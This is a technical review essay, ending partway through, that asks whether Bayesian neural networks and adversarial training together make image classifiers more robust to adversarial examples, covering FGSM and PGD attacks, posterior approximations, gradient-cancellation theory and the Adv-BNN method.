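# Bayesian neural networks and adversarial training: whether they combine to give greater robustness

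## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and Bayesian neural networks

A neural network image classifier turns pixels into class probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Anyone who knows those weights can usually make the network fail by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on fresh adversarial examples computed against its current weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of the single fixed set in an ordinary, deterministic network, and it averages its predictions over weights drawn from that distribution.

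Researchers disagree on whether combining the two methods gives more robustness than adversarial training alone. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, reported large gains from the combination. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, attributed those gains to testing with an attack too weak for a network with random weights.

Three wider views underlie that exchange. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, hold that averaging over the weight distribution protects a network by itself, and they prove a version of this for an idealised limit. Liu and colleagues found that a BNN alone gave no defence, but argued that random weights add to the robustness that adversarial training achieves. The third view is that nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial training. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking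 Bayes*, come close to this view when they write that, after almost a decade of proposed defences, only results that rely on adversarial training have "stood the test of time". *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) again compares Bayesian defences with standard adversarial training, using BNNs for handwritten digits and two small regression tasks.

### The attacker and the budget

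A network is robust only relative to a stated attacker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the attacker by the set S of perturbations δ that the attacker may add to an input x. For images, S usually contains every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget, even if it changes all the pixels at once. This condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest entry in δ.

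On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Some papers write this as 8 or 0.031. Liu and colleagues use 0.035, which is almost nine steps. Researchers allow much more on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, often 0.3 of the full brightness range. Its images are nearly pure black and white, and a person can still read them after a change of that size.

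Most of this literature studies white-box attackers, who know the architecture and the weights or, for a BNN, the distribution over the weights. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may have to generate adversarial examples on a different network and hope they transfer. For example, one of the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step attack on its own weights, and 64.2% when the same attack used an independently trained copy to generate the adversarial examples.

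### FGSM and PGD

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such small changes can fool a network because their effects add up across many inputs. This was a simpler explanation than earlier ones, which suspected that networks were too nonlinear or that too few models had been averaged. Take a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the unit's output by εmn. If ε and m stay fixed, this increase grows in proportion to n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with ε = 8/255 and weights averaging 0.01 in magnitude, the output rises by about 0.96, with each input contributing only about 0.0003 on average.

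Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues supposed them linear enough for the same trick to work on the loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the true label y a low probability. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

Here w stands for the weights, and computing the gradient with respect to the input takes a single backward pass through the network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a maxout network (a deep network of piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

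Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves each pixel by α, and applies the projection Π, which pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start is 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 108, because 109 is outside the budget. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface more accurately than FGSM, which takes a single long step.

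PGD only approximates the worst case, since the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the maxima lay far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from deterministic networks, whereas a network with random weights has a different gradient at the same input for each draw of the weights.

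A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack within that budget. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Much of the dispute over BNNs concerns gaps of about that size.

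### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, weighting the loss on clean digits and the loss on their FGSM versions equally. The error rate of their maxout network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also ran a control that is relevant to any defence based on randomness. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Random noise is on average at right angles to the adversarial perturbation, so a network learns little from it about the worst case.

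Mądry and colleagues turned the procedure into a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to the input that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the resulting adversarial examples, and takes an ordinary training step on them. By Danskin's theorem, this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

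Robustness depended on the strength of the inner attack and the size of the network. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned only the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. Mądry and colleagues reached the 45.8% quoted above by training a wide network against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. This lowered clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

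Both figures have since risen a good deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyses the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Across all 98 entries at that ε, clean accuracy averages 87.49% and robust accuracy 53.44%. The average loss of clean accuracy, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, is 7.59 points. Robust accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small human study in which people classified about 90% of AutoAttack images correctly, since roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original label.

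### From prior to mean prediction

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, usually the set that makes the training labels most probable. Many other sets would fit the labels about as well and yet disagree on new inputs. Bayesian inference keeps them all, each in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, often a broad Gaussian around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well weights w account for the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two into the posterior:

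$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

To classify a new input x, one averages the class probabilities over the posterior. In practice this means drawing M sets of weights, running the network once with each, and taking the mean:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

This is the mean prediction, and the BNN outputs the class with the highest probability under it. Carbone and colleagues point out that a deterministic network is a limiting case of this scheme, in which all the posterior's probability is at its highest point.

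The posterior of a BNN is a distribution over millions of dimensions with many separate peaks, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Every BNN in this literature therefore uses an approximation. These approximations differ greatly in how much computation they need and how closely they match the true posterior, so a result for one kind of BNN need not hold for another.

### Three ways to approximate the posterior

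**Variational inference** replaces the posterior by a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. One cannot compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, but by Bayes' rule it satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big) = \log p(D) - \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) \Big\}$$

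The term log p(D) does not depend on q, so maximising the expression in braces minimises the divergence. Because a divergence is never negative, the expression can never exceed log p(D), the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first part rewards weights that fit the data, and its second penalises a q that differs from the prior.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) made this practical for neural networks with a method called Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A training step draws standard Gaussian noise z, sets w = μ + σz, computes the usual gradients for that w, and rescales them into updates for μ and σ. This doubles the number of parameters but adds little computation to ordinary backpropagation. The approximation has limited accuracy because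 independent Gaussians describe only one peak of the posterior and ignore every correlation between weights. Liu and colleagues, who use it in Adv-BNN, acknowledge that weights within one convolutional filter seem to be highly correlated, and say they chose it for simplicity and speed.

**Monte Carlo dropout** requires even less computation. Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. In the appendix, they show that a network of any depth with dropout before every weight layer approximates a deep Gaussian process, an established Bayesian model. To make predictions, one leaves dropout switched on and averages several passes through the network. Training requires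 no extra computation, and an existing dropout network becomes a BNN without any change to its weights. However, the approximating family is very restricted, because the only randomness is in which units are on or off.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** samples from the posterior instead of fitting a simple distribution to it. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion through many small "leapfrog" steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error from moving in discrete steps. In the long run, the accepted positions are draws from the true posterior, so researchers use HMC as the reference for judging methods that need less computation.

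HMC takes an enormous amount of computation, because every leapfrog step needs the gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network, using 512 Google TPU chips. Each draw took 70,248 leapfrog steps. They ran three chains of 290 draws each, which took about 61 million passes over the data, including the first 50 draws of each chain, which they discarded. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters, though Carbone and colleagues applied it to an MNIST network with about 1.8 million.

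Even that effort does not settle what the posterior looks like. Izmailov and colleagues compared their HMC chains and found that about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images passed a standard check for agreement, while some individual weights plainly failed it. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reused the same draws and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. The chains agree well on ordinary test images but less well on corrupted ones, which makes it hard to treat HMC results as definitive on robustness.

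HMC is still useful for measuring how inaccurate methods that need less computation can be. Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with those of HMC and found that standard variational inference matched them less closely than deep ensembles did. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. They were also surprised to find that the HMC network was the least accurate of the methods they tried on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. At high intensities, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. These corruptions are not adversarial attacks, but the result suggests that approximating the posterior more accurately does not necessarily make a network more robust.

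### Two sources of uncertainty

A BNN's draws can disagree, and the disagreement carries information that a single network lacks. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy H of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. Feng and colleagues use the standard split of the entropy of the mean prediction:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y \mid x, w)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big] + I(y; w)$$

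The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected data uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual draws' predictions. It is high when each network on its own spreads its probability over several labels, as with a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. The second term, the mutual information between label and weights, is the epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which network is right. It shows up as disagreement among the draws.

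With two classes and two draws of the weights, one draw might give the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The mean prediction is then 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each draw alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both draws instead give 0.5 and 0.5, the mean prediction and the total of 1 bit stay the same, but all of it is data uncertainty because the two predictions are identical. If both draws give 0.95 and 0.05, the total falls to 0.29 bits and the epistemic part is again zero, whether the class they favour is right or wrong.

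### Why a Bayesian network might resist attack

A gradient attack on a deterministic network follows a single gradient to decide how to change the input. An attacker facing a BNN must find one perturbation that worsens the average over many networks drawn from the posterior, and their gradients may point in different directions. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss for half the draws and lowers it equally for the other half. The average gradient for that pixel is then zero, so the attacker can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the pixel. Carbone and colleagues report this kind of cancellation on MNIST images, where the gradients of individual draws were far from zero but their average shrank towards zero as the number of draws grew.

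Training with random weights may also make the network itself more stable. Blundell and colleagues remark that what a BNN learns has to be robust to perturbation of the weights, since every training step uses a slightly different set. Small changes to the input and to the first layer's weights both shift the same sums passed to the next layer, so a network that learns to tolerate one could also become somewhat tolerant of the other. However, the weight noise is random, while an attacker chooses the change to the input, and Goodfellow and colleagues' control with noisy inputs gives some reason for caution.

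Epistemic uncertainty might also help a BNN detect attacks. If adversarial examples lie away from the training data, the data has not forced the posterior draws to agree on them, so disagreement among the draws might reveal an attack even when the BNN's prediction is wrong. Feng and colleagues accept that a BNN's uncertainty could plausibly identify adversarial examples in principle, though they go on to reject claims of inherent robustness.

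Before any of these papers on BNNs, Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea that single networks have quirks that averaging over many models would remove. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds and averaged them. The ensemble still had an error rate of 91.1% on FGSM examples aimed at the whole ensemble, and 87.9% on examples aimed at just one member. Separately trained networks are not draws from a posterior, but defenders of BNNs have to show that posterior draws disagree in a way that such networks do not.

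## The theoretical case that averaging over a posterior protects a network

Two lines of theory support the idea that a BNN can resist attack without adversarial training. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) argue that a network that becomes unsure away from its training data cannot be confidently wrong there. Carbone and colleagues argue that the gradients an attacker follows cancel when averaged over the posterior.

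### Idealised networks that are never confidently wrong

Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the network gives it an unjustifiably confident answer, for example a probability above 0.9 for the wrong class. They prove that a BNN has no such inputs if it fits its training set perfectly and meets two other conditions. Its architecture must be invariant to every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as a small shift of a photograph. Its epistemic uncertainty must also rise quickly enough as inputs get farther from the training data.

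The network's output is continuous, so each training image, and each transformed copy of one, has a small ball around it in which the probability of the correct class stays above 0.9. The proof assumes that epistemic uncertainty outside these balls exceeds 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 0.9 to 0.1 split. Total entropy is at least as large as its epistemic part, so with two classes, neither class's probability can reach 0.9 there.

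This is a weaker guarantee than robust accuracy. Continuity sets no minimum radius for the balls, so an attack with an ordinary perturbation budget might move an input well outside them. The network could then give the wrong class a probability of 0.6, which Gal and Smith treat as "don't know" but robust accuracy counts as an error. They also say they have not proved that any network meets their conditions.

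Real networks meet neither condition. Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label of a natural image, let alone build them into an architecture. A BNN that lacks the right invariances may still avoid confident errors, but only by abstaining on many valid inputs. Its uncertainty also depends heavily on how the posterior is approximated. Gal and Smith mapped the epistemic uncertainty of two MNIST networks and found that the dropout network had "holes", regions where it was confident about images far from any training digit, while the HMC network had none.

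They also attacked an HMC network on synthetic digits. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, the attack changed the network's prediction on 14% of images, against 52% for a deterministic network. Random noise of the same size changed 10% of the HMC network's predictions and 3% of the deterministic network's. The HMC network was therefore less stable under noise, but the attack changed only slightly more of its predictions than noise did. However, the attack computed each gradient from a single new sample of the weights, so the gradients were noisy.

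### Attacks that leave the data surface

The argument about gradients starts from the fact that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for instance, are always black. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 95% of the variance is captured by 153 directions in MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and by 216 in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values. Theorists idealise this by assuming that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

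Suppose a network has far more parameters than it needs and unlimited training data. Earlier results on very wide networks show that gradient descent then brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface. Because the loss is constant along the surface, any gradient an attacker can use must point off it, in directions where the training data never constrained the network.

Networks that make the same predictions on the surface can have different slopes off it. Carbone and colleagues take a trained network and add a function that is zero on the surface but reverses the network's slope off it at the point under attack. A large enough network can represent the sum. So for every network with an off-surface slope v, another makes the same predictions on the data but has the slope −v. Both fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior, such as a very wide Gaussian, they should have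 the same posterior probability. Their slopes then cancel in the average, even though an attacker could fool each network separately.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Carbone and colleagues' paper noticed a gap in this proof. It shows that an opposite network exists, but not that the average slope is zero, because the networks with slope v might together have more posterior probability than those with slope −v. Most of the same group later wrote a longer paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), which calls the earlier step a conjecture and proves a version of it using Gaussian processes.

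### The theorem for infinitely wide networks

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. If the weights of a BNN have independent Gaussian priors with suitably scaled variances, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. This helps because the posterior mean of a Gaussian process has a simple form, a weighted sum of kernels centred on the N training points:

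$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, K(x, x_i)$$

The coefficients a_i depend on the training data but not on x. Bortolussi and colleagues assume that

- the network is infinitely wide, with independent Gaussian priors on its weights;
- predictions average over the exact posterior;
- the data lie on a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin.

For any point x on that subspace and any direction v at right angles to it, they then prove that the network's output f has an average slope of zero:

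$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[\, v \cdot \nabla_x f(x, w) \,\big] = 0$$

The proof is easiest to follow for a kernel that depends only on the dot product of its inputs, K(x, x_i) = g(x · x_i). Its slope in the direction v is g′(x · x_i)(v · x_i). Every training point lies on the subspace, so v · x_i = 0 and each term of the sum has zero slope. The kernel of a wide, fully connected BNN also depends on the length of x, but the slope of x · x in the direction v is 2(v · x), which is zero as well. The result covers regression and classification with any number of training points. Unlimited data matter only for removing the gradient along the surface.

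### Cancellation in two dimensions

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and all the training data lie on the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0. The label is positive if x₁ is positive. Let the posterior contain two equally probable networks with outputs x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂. At the point (1, 0), both output 1. If an attacker raises x₂ by 0.3, the outputs become 2.5 and −0.5, so the second network misclassifies the point. Lowering x₂ by 0.3 makes the first network misclassify it instead. The average output stays at 1 in both cases.

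The two networks are equally probable because x₂ was zero throughout training, so the weights that multiply it had no effect on the fit. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the posterior of such a weight is the same as its prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of all these weights gives an equally probable network with the same predictions on the data and the opposite slope along x₂. This argument holds for fully connected networks of any size, not only infinitely wide ones, as long as the data surface is flat, the prior treats all input directions alike and the posterior is exact.

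Bortolussi and colleagues measured the effect with data on the line x₁ = x₂. In one of their settings, the average slope off the line for an HMC network was 0.113 with 16 hidden units and 0.048 with 512. Single networks of the same sizes, trained by ordinary gradient descent, had slopes of 0.434 and 0.123. By the sign-flip argument, exact sampling should give an average slope of zero at every width, so some of the remaining slope in the HMC networks probably comes from imperfect sampling. As the theorem would lead one to expect, individual draws still had steep slopes, so the variance of the slope did not vanish.

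### What a vanishing gradient leaves open

The 2020 theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, while the 2022 theorem concerns the gradient of the output. The difference is important. For the squared loss (f − y)², the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = 2\,(f(x,w) - y)\,\nabla_x f(x,w)$$

If the loss is exactly zero, then f = y and the loss gradient is zero in every direction, off the surface as well as along it. This is true of each network individually, so averaging has nothing to cancel. Another reviewer of Carbone and colleagues proposed a similar shortcut, arguing that with enough data the posterior concentrates around the best weights, where the loss is at its minimum. But a deterministic network at its minimum has the same property and can still be easy to fool, because PGD starts from a random point near the image, where f and y already differ and the gradient is not zero. The output's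 gradient is a better guide, because it can be large in a single network even when the loss is zero.

A zero average slope for the output does not rule out adversarial examples either, since it describes the function only at the data point. If the two networks in the example are changed to x₁ + 5x₂ − 20x₂² and x₁ − 5x₂ − 20x₂², they still fit the data perfectly and their slopes in x₂ at (1, 0) still cancel. But their average is now x₁ − 20x₂², which falls from 1 to −0.8 when x₂ moves by 0.3 in either direction. An attack that uses only the gradient at (1, 0) would not change x₂, but one that starts from a small nonzero x₂ would succeed.

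BNNs do change their predictions away from the surface. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the average prediction of a BNN with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) depends on inputs that were always zero in training. A single network at the peak of the posterior ignores those inputs, because the prior pulls their weights to zero. They connect this difference to the poor performance of HMC on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images made blocky by the strongest level of one corruption, a BNN was 44% accurate and the single network 69%. These results show that averaging over weights that the training data do not constrain can be worse than setting them to zero. They do not show that the BNN fails within a small budget, because such corruptions are much larger than adversarial perturbations.

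An attacker can use even very small gradients. FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a slope of 0.0001 moves a pixel as far as a slope of 1. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM could still work if the average gradient shrinks but its signs remain meaningful.

### The average loss and the mean prediction

A BNN chooses its class from the mean prediction, whereas the 2020 theorem is about the average of the individual networks' losses. Write p_i for the probability that draw i gives to the true class, and L_i = −log p_i for its loss. The loss of the mean prediction has the gradient

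$$\nabla_x \Big( -\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \Big) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \, \nabla_x L_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This is also an average of the individual gradients, but it gives more weight to networks that assign the true class a higher probability. Suppose two networks drawn from the posterior assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class, and their loss gradients for some pixel are +1 and −1. The plain average is zero, but the weighted average is 0.8, so an attacker following it would raise the pixel's value.

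Under the ideal conditions, it makes no difference whether an attack uses the average loss or the loss of the mean prediction. Each network and its mirror image give a point on the surface the same probability, so their off-surface gradients cancel either way. In a real BNN, the sampled networks disagree and have no exact mirror images, so the average loss gradient may vanish while the mean prediction still has a gradient that an attack can use. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the mean prediction, and note that attacking the average loss is weaker when the loss is convex.

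### Finite networks, curved data and approximate posteriors

The assumption that the data lie on a flat surface is probably the least realistic. If they lie on a circle, the other training points are all on one side of the tangent line at x. Those points give information about the slope perpendicular to the circle at x, so positive and negative slopes in that direction are no longer equally probable. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat near any point. This is plausible, but they do not prove it or bound the error.

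Finite width makes this harder to assess. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) explains that in the infinite-width limit, the prior fixes the kernel in advance and the network no longer learns features from the data. It also reports that finite networks depart systematically from the Gaussian process predictions. The sign-flip argument still holds on flat data, but on curved data one would need to know which training points a finite network represents as close to each other, and a fixed kernel may not predict that well.

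With finite data, the network still makes mistakes on the surface, and an attacker can move an input towards them without leaving it. Carbone and colleagues tested convergence to the limit on half-moons, a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. The average loss gradient shrank as they added hidden units and training points, though a falling loss would also shrink it. They write that no rigorous diagnostic exists for how close a given network is to the limit. They also offer no guarantee for variational inference, whose average gradients on MNIST shrank more slowly than those of HMC as the number of samples grew.

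Feng and colleagues accept the analysis of the infinite limit and dispute only the experiments, attributing the high accuracy reported on MNIST to faulty attacks. They add that the theory does not seem to support the claimed experimental results.

### Whether the protection is specific to Bayesian averaging

Melamed and colleagues studied the same flat geometry in deterministic networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Gradient descent on the hidden layer's weights changed only the part that lies along the data surface, so the off-surface part kept its random initial values. This leaves a large gradient off the surface, and they prove that under further conditions a small step in that direction changes the network's answer. A deterministic network of this kind is therefore vulnerable in the way the Bayesian argument assumes.

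However, Melamed and colleagues also found that starting from smaller random weights, or adding a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), makes a single network more robust to off-surface perturbations without any averaging. Their result also suggests that the cancellation does not need a posterior. The initial weights are symmetric around zero and training leaves their off-surface part unchanged, so the off-surface slopes of many networks trained from different random starts would also cancel on average. Carbone and colleagues think it unlikely that the posterior is the only ensemble with this property. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that averaging twelve separately trained networks gave almost no protection on real digits.

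These alternatives make the choice of baseline crucial. Carbone and colleagues compared their BNNs' accuracy under FGSM and PGD with their accuracy under random noise, but included no deterministic network. A third NeurIPS reviewer objected that this test therefore could not show that BNNs resist gradient attacks better than ordinary networks. A separate experiment ran FGSM on deterministic networks, but it measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, and the attack budget differed between training methods. The 2022 paper added a network trained by gradient descent to the accuracy test. The results of Melamed and colleagues suggest that the comparison should also include strongly regularised networks.

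### Bayesian adversarial spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, a toy problem that allows almost exact inference. They proved that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere has errors within a distance of order 1/√d of typical points, where d is the number of dimensions. This applies to a BNN's mean prediction as much as to a single network, so averaging can help on the sphere only if it makes errors rarer or less confident.

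Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, used 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. Their model was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which is simple enough for a sampling method to draw accurately from its posterior. The attacker could search an entire sphere for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability. Unlike the usual attack, this one had no perturbation budget and never left the data surface.

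| Method | Average probability of the true class on ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class under attack | Same attack points, new set of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (posterior peak) | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Posterior sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

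Posterior sampling removed the model's false confidence, but the wrong class still had a probability of 0.558, enough to make it the prediction. When Bekasov and Murray drew a second set of 1,000 models from the posterior, the wrong class got only 0.205 at the same points, so the attack had partly exploited the particular draws it was run against. The worst case for the exact posterior is probably between these two values.

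The bootstrap ensemble, whose members each train on a random resample of the data, failed almost completely. Carbone and colleagues cite this failure in support of their theory, arguing that resampling creates variety along the data surface but not off it. That explanation does not fit the experiment well, because the attack stayed on the sphere.

Variational inference came close to posterior sampling against the first set of draws, although it visibly misrepresented the posterior by excluding large weights. A more flexible variational approximation matched the posterior's shape better but did worse under attack, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.678. The largest improvement on plain posterior sampling came from a prior that drew all the weights around a shared mean. It lowered the probability of the wrong class to 0.341, so the model was right even at the worst point the attack found.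 Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they knew that a sphere is symmetric in its coordinates. Gal and Smith's condition on architecture requires this kind of knowledge, which nobody has in full for photographs.

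## The case that Bayesian weights add to adversarial training

The theory of cancelling gradients is about BNNs trained on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues posted Adv-BNN in 2018 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2019. It rests on the more modest idea that a BNN may make adversarial training work better even if it has no robustness of its own. The method grew out of an earlier defence by the same lead author, which added random noise to a network with fixed weights.

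### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, placed a noise layer before every convolutional layer of an image classifier. The layer adds fresh Gaussian noise to the numbers passing through it, so each forward pass in effect uses a different network. Their method, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), classifies an image by running it through the network several times and adding up the class probabilities. It behaves like an ensemble but requires storing only one network, whereas a hundred copies of AlexNet, a 240 MB classifier, would take up 24 GB.

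The network also has to be trained with the noise. In the RSE experiments, adding noise only at test time to a network trained without it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 20%, even with no attack.

They give two reasons why RSE should resist attack. The attacker's gradients become noisy, and training with noise also makes the loss flatter. For a small noise vector z with variance σ², a Taylor expansion of the average loss gives

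$$\mathbb{E}_z[L(z)] \approx L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_z^2 L(0)\big)$$

The noise averages to zero, so the first-order term disappears, leaving a penalty on curvature. Liu and colleagues treat this as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the loss to the change in the input that causes it. That step is loose, because a loss that rises in a straight line has no curvature, however steep it is. The two penalties are still connected under the usual cross-entropy loss, because part of the curvature consists of squared slopes of the network's outputs, but that part shrinks as the network becomes very confident.

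RSE did well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and uses a constant c to balance the size of the change to the input against its effect on the classifier. At c = 0.03, RSE kept 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best other defense in the main comparison kept 47.9% and an undefended network kept 8.9%. At c = 0.2, RSE kept 34.8%. Adversarial training with PGD was slightly more robust than RSE but took about ten times as long to train.

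RSE thus came close to matching adversarial training by a different method, which made combining the two attractive. But RSE requires choosing the noise level by hand. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard convolutional network, used a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before all the others. More noise improved accuracy against strong attacks but reduced it against weak ones. In the Adv-BNN paper, Liu and colleagues argue that adding noise "blindly to all the layers" is not the best use of randomness. If the noise is in the weights, training can use variational inference to set a separate noise level for each weight.

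### The objective

Adv-BNN uses the independent Gaussian weights of Bayes by Backprop, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation written as σ = exp(s) to keep it positive. With N training images, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu,\,s}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i,\, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

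This is the ELBO, except that the likelihood of the label is computed at the worst input within the budget instead of at the original input. The minimum is outside the expectation, so a single perturbation is chosen against the whole distribution of weights. Feng and colleagues object that q no longer approximates the posterior once the ELBO is changed in this way.

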